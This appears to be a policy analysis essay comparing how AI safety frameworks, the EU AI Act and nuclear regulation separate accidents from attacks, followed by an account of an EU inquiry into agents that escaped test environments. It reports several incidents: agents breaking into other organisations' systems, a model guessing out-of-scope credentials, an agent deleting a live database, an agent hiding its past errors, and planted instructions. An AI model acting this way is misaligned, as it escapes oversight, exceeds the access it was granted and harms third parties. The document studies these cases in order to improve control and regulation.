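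Some defences against adversaries, such as a filter for planted instructions, do nothing about ordinary mistakes. Shah and colleagues' reassurance depends on companies continuing to apply ordinary safety engineering. OpenAI failed to apply its usual safeguards before the Hugging Face intrusion, which shows that even a leading developer may not do so.

### Malfunctions, errors and attacks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, groups misalignment with reliability problems rather than with malicious use. Its main categories are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes criminal activity, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions include "reliability challenges" and "loss of control".

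According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the reliability problems include invented facts, flawed code and misleading medical advice, and no combination of current methods eliminates them. Agents could make them worse because people have less chance to step in before a failure causes harm. A model that escapes human control on purpose falls in the same category as one that gets a medical fact wrong. The grouping makes sense in that nobody asked for either failure, but an overseer who used it to decide how to test would treat a possible adversary as a reliability problem.

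The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023 for voluntary use, lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. Resilience is the ability to withstand or recover from unexpected adverse events. Security includes resilience and adds protection against attacks, so the framework partly merges the two. Organisations using the framework are meant to estimate the likelihood of each impact from evidence such as past uses and public incident reports. That evidence is reasonable for estimating errors, but it can mislead an organisation about an attacker who responds to its defences.

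Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses errors and attacks in separate, consecutive paragraphs. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. The first paragraph requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and lists redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. The second requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses, for instance by poisoning training data or crafting inputs that make a model err.

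A misaligned model is not a third party, so its conduct fits the paragraph on faults better than the one on attacks. But redundancy is a poor remedy if the spare is another copy of the same model. Applied to the PocketOS deletion, the schemes would give roughly these results, supposing for the sake of comparison that Article 15 covered the agent:

| Cause of the deletion | Google DeepMind | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Article 15 |
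|---|---|---|---|
| The agent confuses live with staging | Mistake, or misalignment if it "knew" | Malfunction | Errors and faults |
| A stranger plants an instruction | No clear place | Closest to malicious use | Attacks |
| The agent hides its past errors | Misalignment | Malfunction | Closest to errors and faults |

The leading companies' frameworks focus on catastrophe and barely cover ordinary error. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks AI abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It describes safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models, but no separate set for an aligned model that makes mistakes. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, focuses on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by models with wide access, and automated research.

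This focus makes sense for weapons, where the danger depends on what a model can do. The harm an agent can do by accident depends more on its permissions. The PocketOS agent needed only a token to delete the database, not any rare ability, so a framework that acts when a model crosses a capability threshold would not have flagged it.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) traces some of the difficulty to standards written for narrower AI systems. It separates problems on which experts lack consensus, problems where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and problems where people agree on what to do but do it badly. By this division, estimating how likely an AI is to have a hidden aim is a problem of the first kind, because nobody has an agreed method, while giving an agent a token that can delete everything is a problem of the third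 kind, because companies already know they shouldn't.

The standards also define risk differently. ISO 31000, a general standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety definition because their subject is protecting people. That definition suits random faults well. For failures that an adversary chooses, assessors must either estimate a probability that changes with the defence or use the broader definition, which gives less guidance on how much protection is enough.

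### Nuclear power's two design bases

Nuclear regulators have treated accidents and attacks separately for decades. A design basis accident is one that a plant must withstand without releasing more radioactive material than the rules allow. A standard example is a break in the largest pipe of the reactor's cooling system. The emergency cooling must work even if one of its own components fails at the same time. Engineers choose these accidents by analysing the plant and data on how pipes, pumps and valves fail.

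A design basis threat describes the attackers a plant must be able to resist, including their numbers, weapons, vehicles, skills and help from insiders. Governments base it on intelligence about real adversaries and keep the details secret. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests the guards with mock attacks at least once every three years. The design basis threat specifies what attackers can do, so the plant doesn't need to estimate how often an attack will come. One design basis cannot simply replace the other, since a saboteur who can reach one pump may also disable its spare.

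The safety and security regimes diverged partly because safety lessons are easier to share than security weaknesses. They also divide responsibility differently, since an operator must deal with accidents at its own plant but can't be expected to defend it against an army. In 1967, after an objector argued that a planned reactor in Florida was exposed to attack from Cuba, the US regulator ruled that operators did not have to design plants to withstand attacks by enemy states.

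When regulators treat security and safety separately, a security measure that would also help in an accident can fail to reach the people who need it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US regulator ordered nuclear plants to prepare to keep their fuel cool even if an explosion or fire destroyed a large part of the site. US officials shared this security measure with Japan's regulator, which did not pass it on to plant operators. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out power and cooling at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that the accident might have been preventable if the operator had known of the American measures and adopted them. Nobody can be sure they would have worked in a flooded plant, but they were relevant to the loss of equipment whether an attack or a natural disaster caused it.

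The International Atomic Energy Agency now asks countries to design safety and security measures together, so that neither compromises the other. Since 2009, US nuclear plants have had to check whether a change made for safety could harm security, or the reverse. Regulators have kept a separate design basis for each, with its own evidence, but they require the people responsible to compare their plans.

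PocketOS could use the same arrangement. Its design basis accident might be the loss of any one volume during the busiest hour of the week, with one backup also unavailable. Its design basis threat might be a stranger who can file unlimited tickets and knows how the filter works, together with an insider who holds the agent's credentials. A misaligned agent would fit the insider's description, and Shah and colleagues recommend treating the model as an insider. The company would have to revise its design basis threat far more often than a power plant does, since a new model or a published attack can change adversaries' capabilities within days.

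### The European inquiry into escaped agents

The European Commission is examining a case that crosses several of these lines. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Officially, the Commission has only asked for information and is assessing the replies.

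Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the inquiry in October. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient. The Office's requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, and it applies equally to an agent that is confused, manipulated or trying to escape.

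The legal dispute is about when in development the incidents happened. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Recital 25, which explains the provision, extends this to product-oriented work as well as science. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the exclusion means the Act does not cover the companies' tests.

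The Commission takes a wider view of developers' duties. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. The Commission must therefore already believe that the Act covers at least some incidents during testing.

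The two positions may be compatible if putting a model on the market brings its earlier development within the developer's duties. The hard case would then be a model that never goes on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face intrusion, and argues that such models may still fall under the Act. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, similarly reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. On that reading, the Act could apply to a model that OpenAI's staff already used for their work, but perhaps not to one that had only been tested.

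The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory. The agents reached real systems during tests that were supposed to stay in the laboratory. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, says the difficulty arises because the Act began as product legislation, built around the moment when a product enters the market.

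Determining whether an incident was a mistake or misalignment can take time. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it took to be within the test's scope. Under Google DeepMind's definitions, this was a mistake if the model had no information showing that the credentials were out of scope, and possibly misalignment if it had such information. Anthropic changed its explanation of its own incidents between July and September, so a duty to report only misalignment would have let the company wait two months before deciding that it had anything to report.

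Gori raises a similar problem about liability. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asks whether a developer whose agent breaks out of a test should only have to say that it did not want this to happen, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent it. The second standard would let a regulator judge the network isolation, permissions and monitoring before anyone has established what the agent was trying to do.
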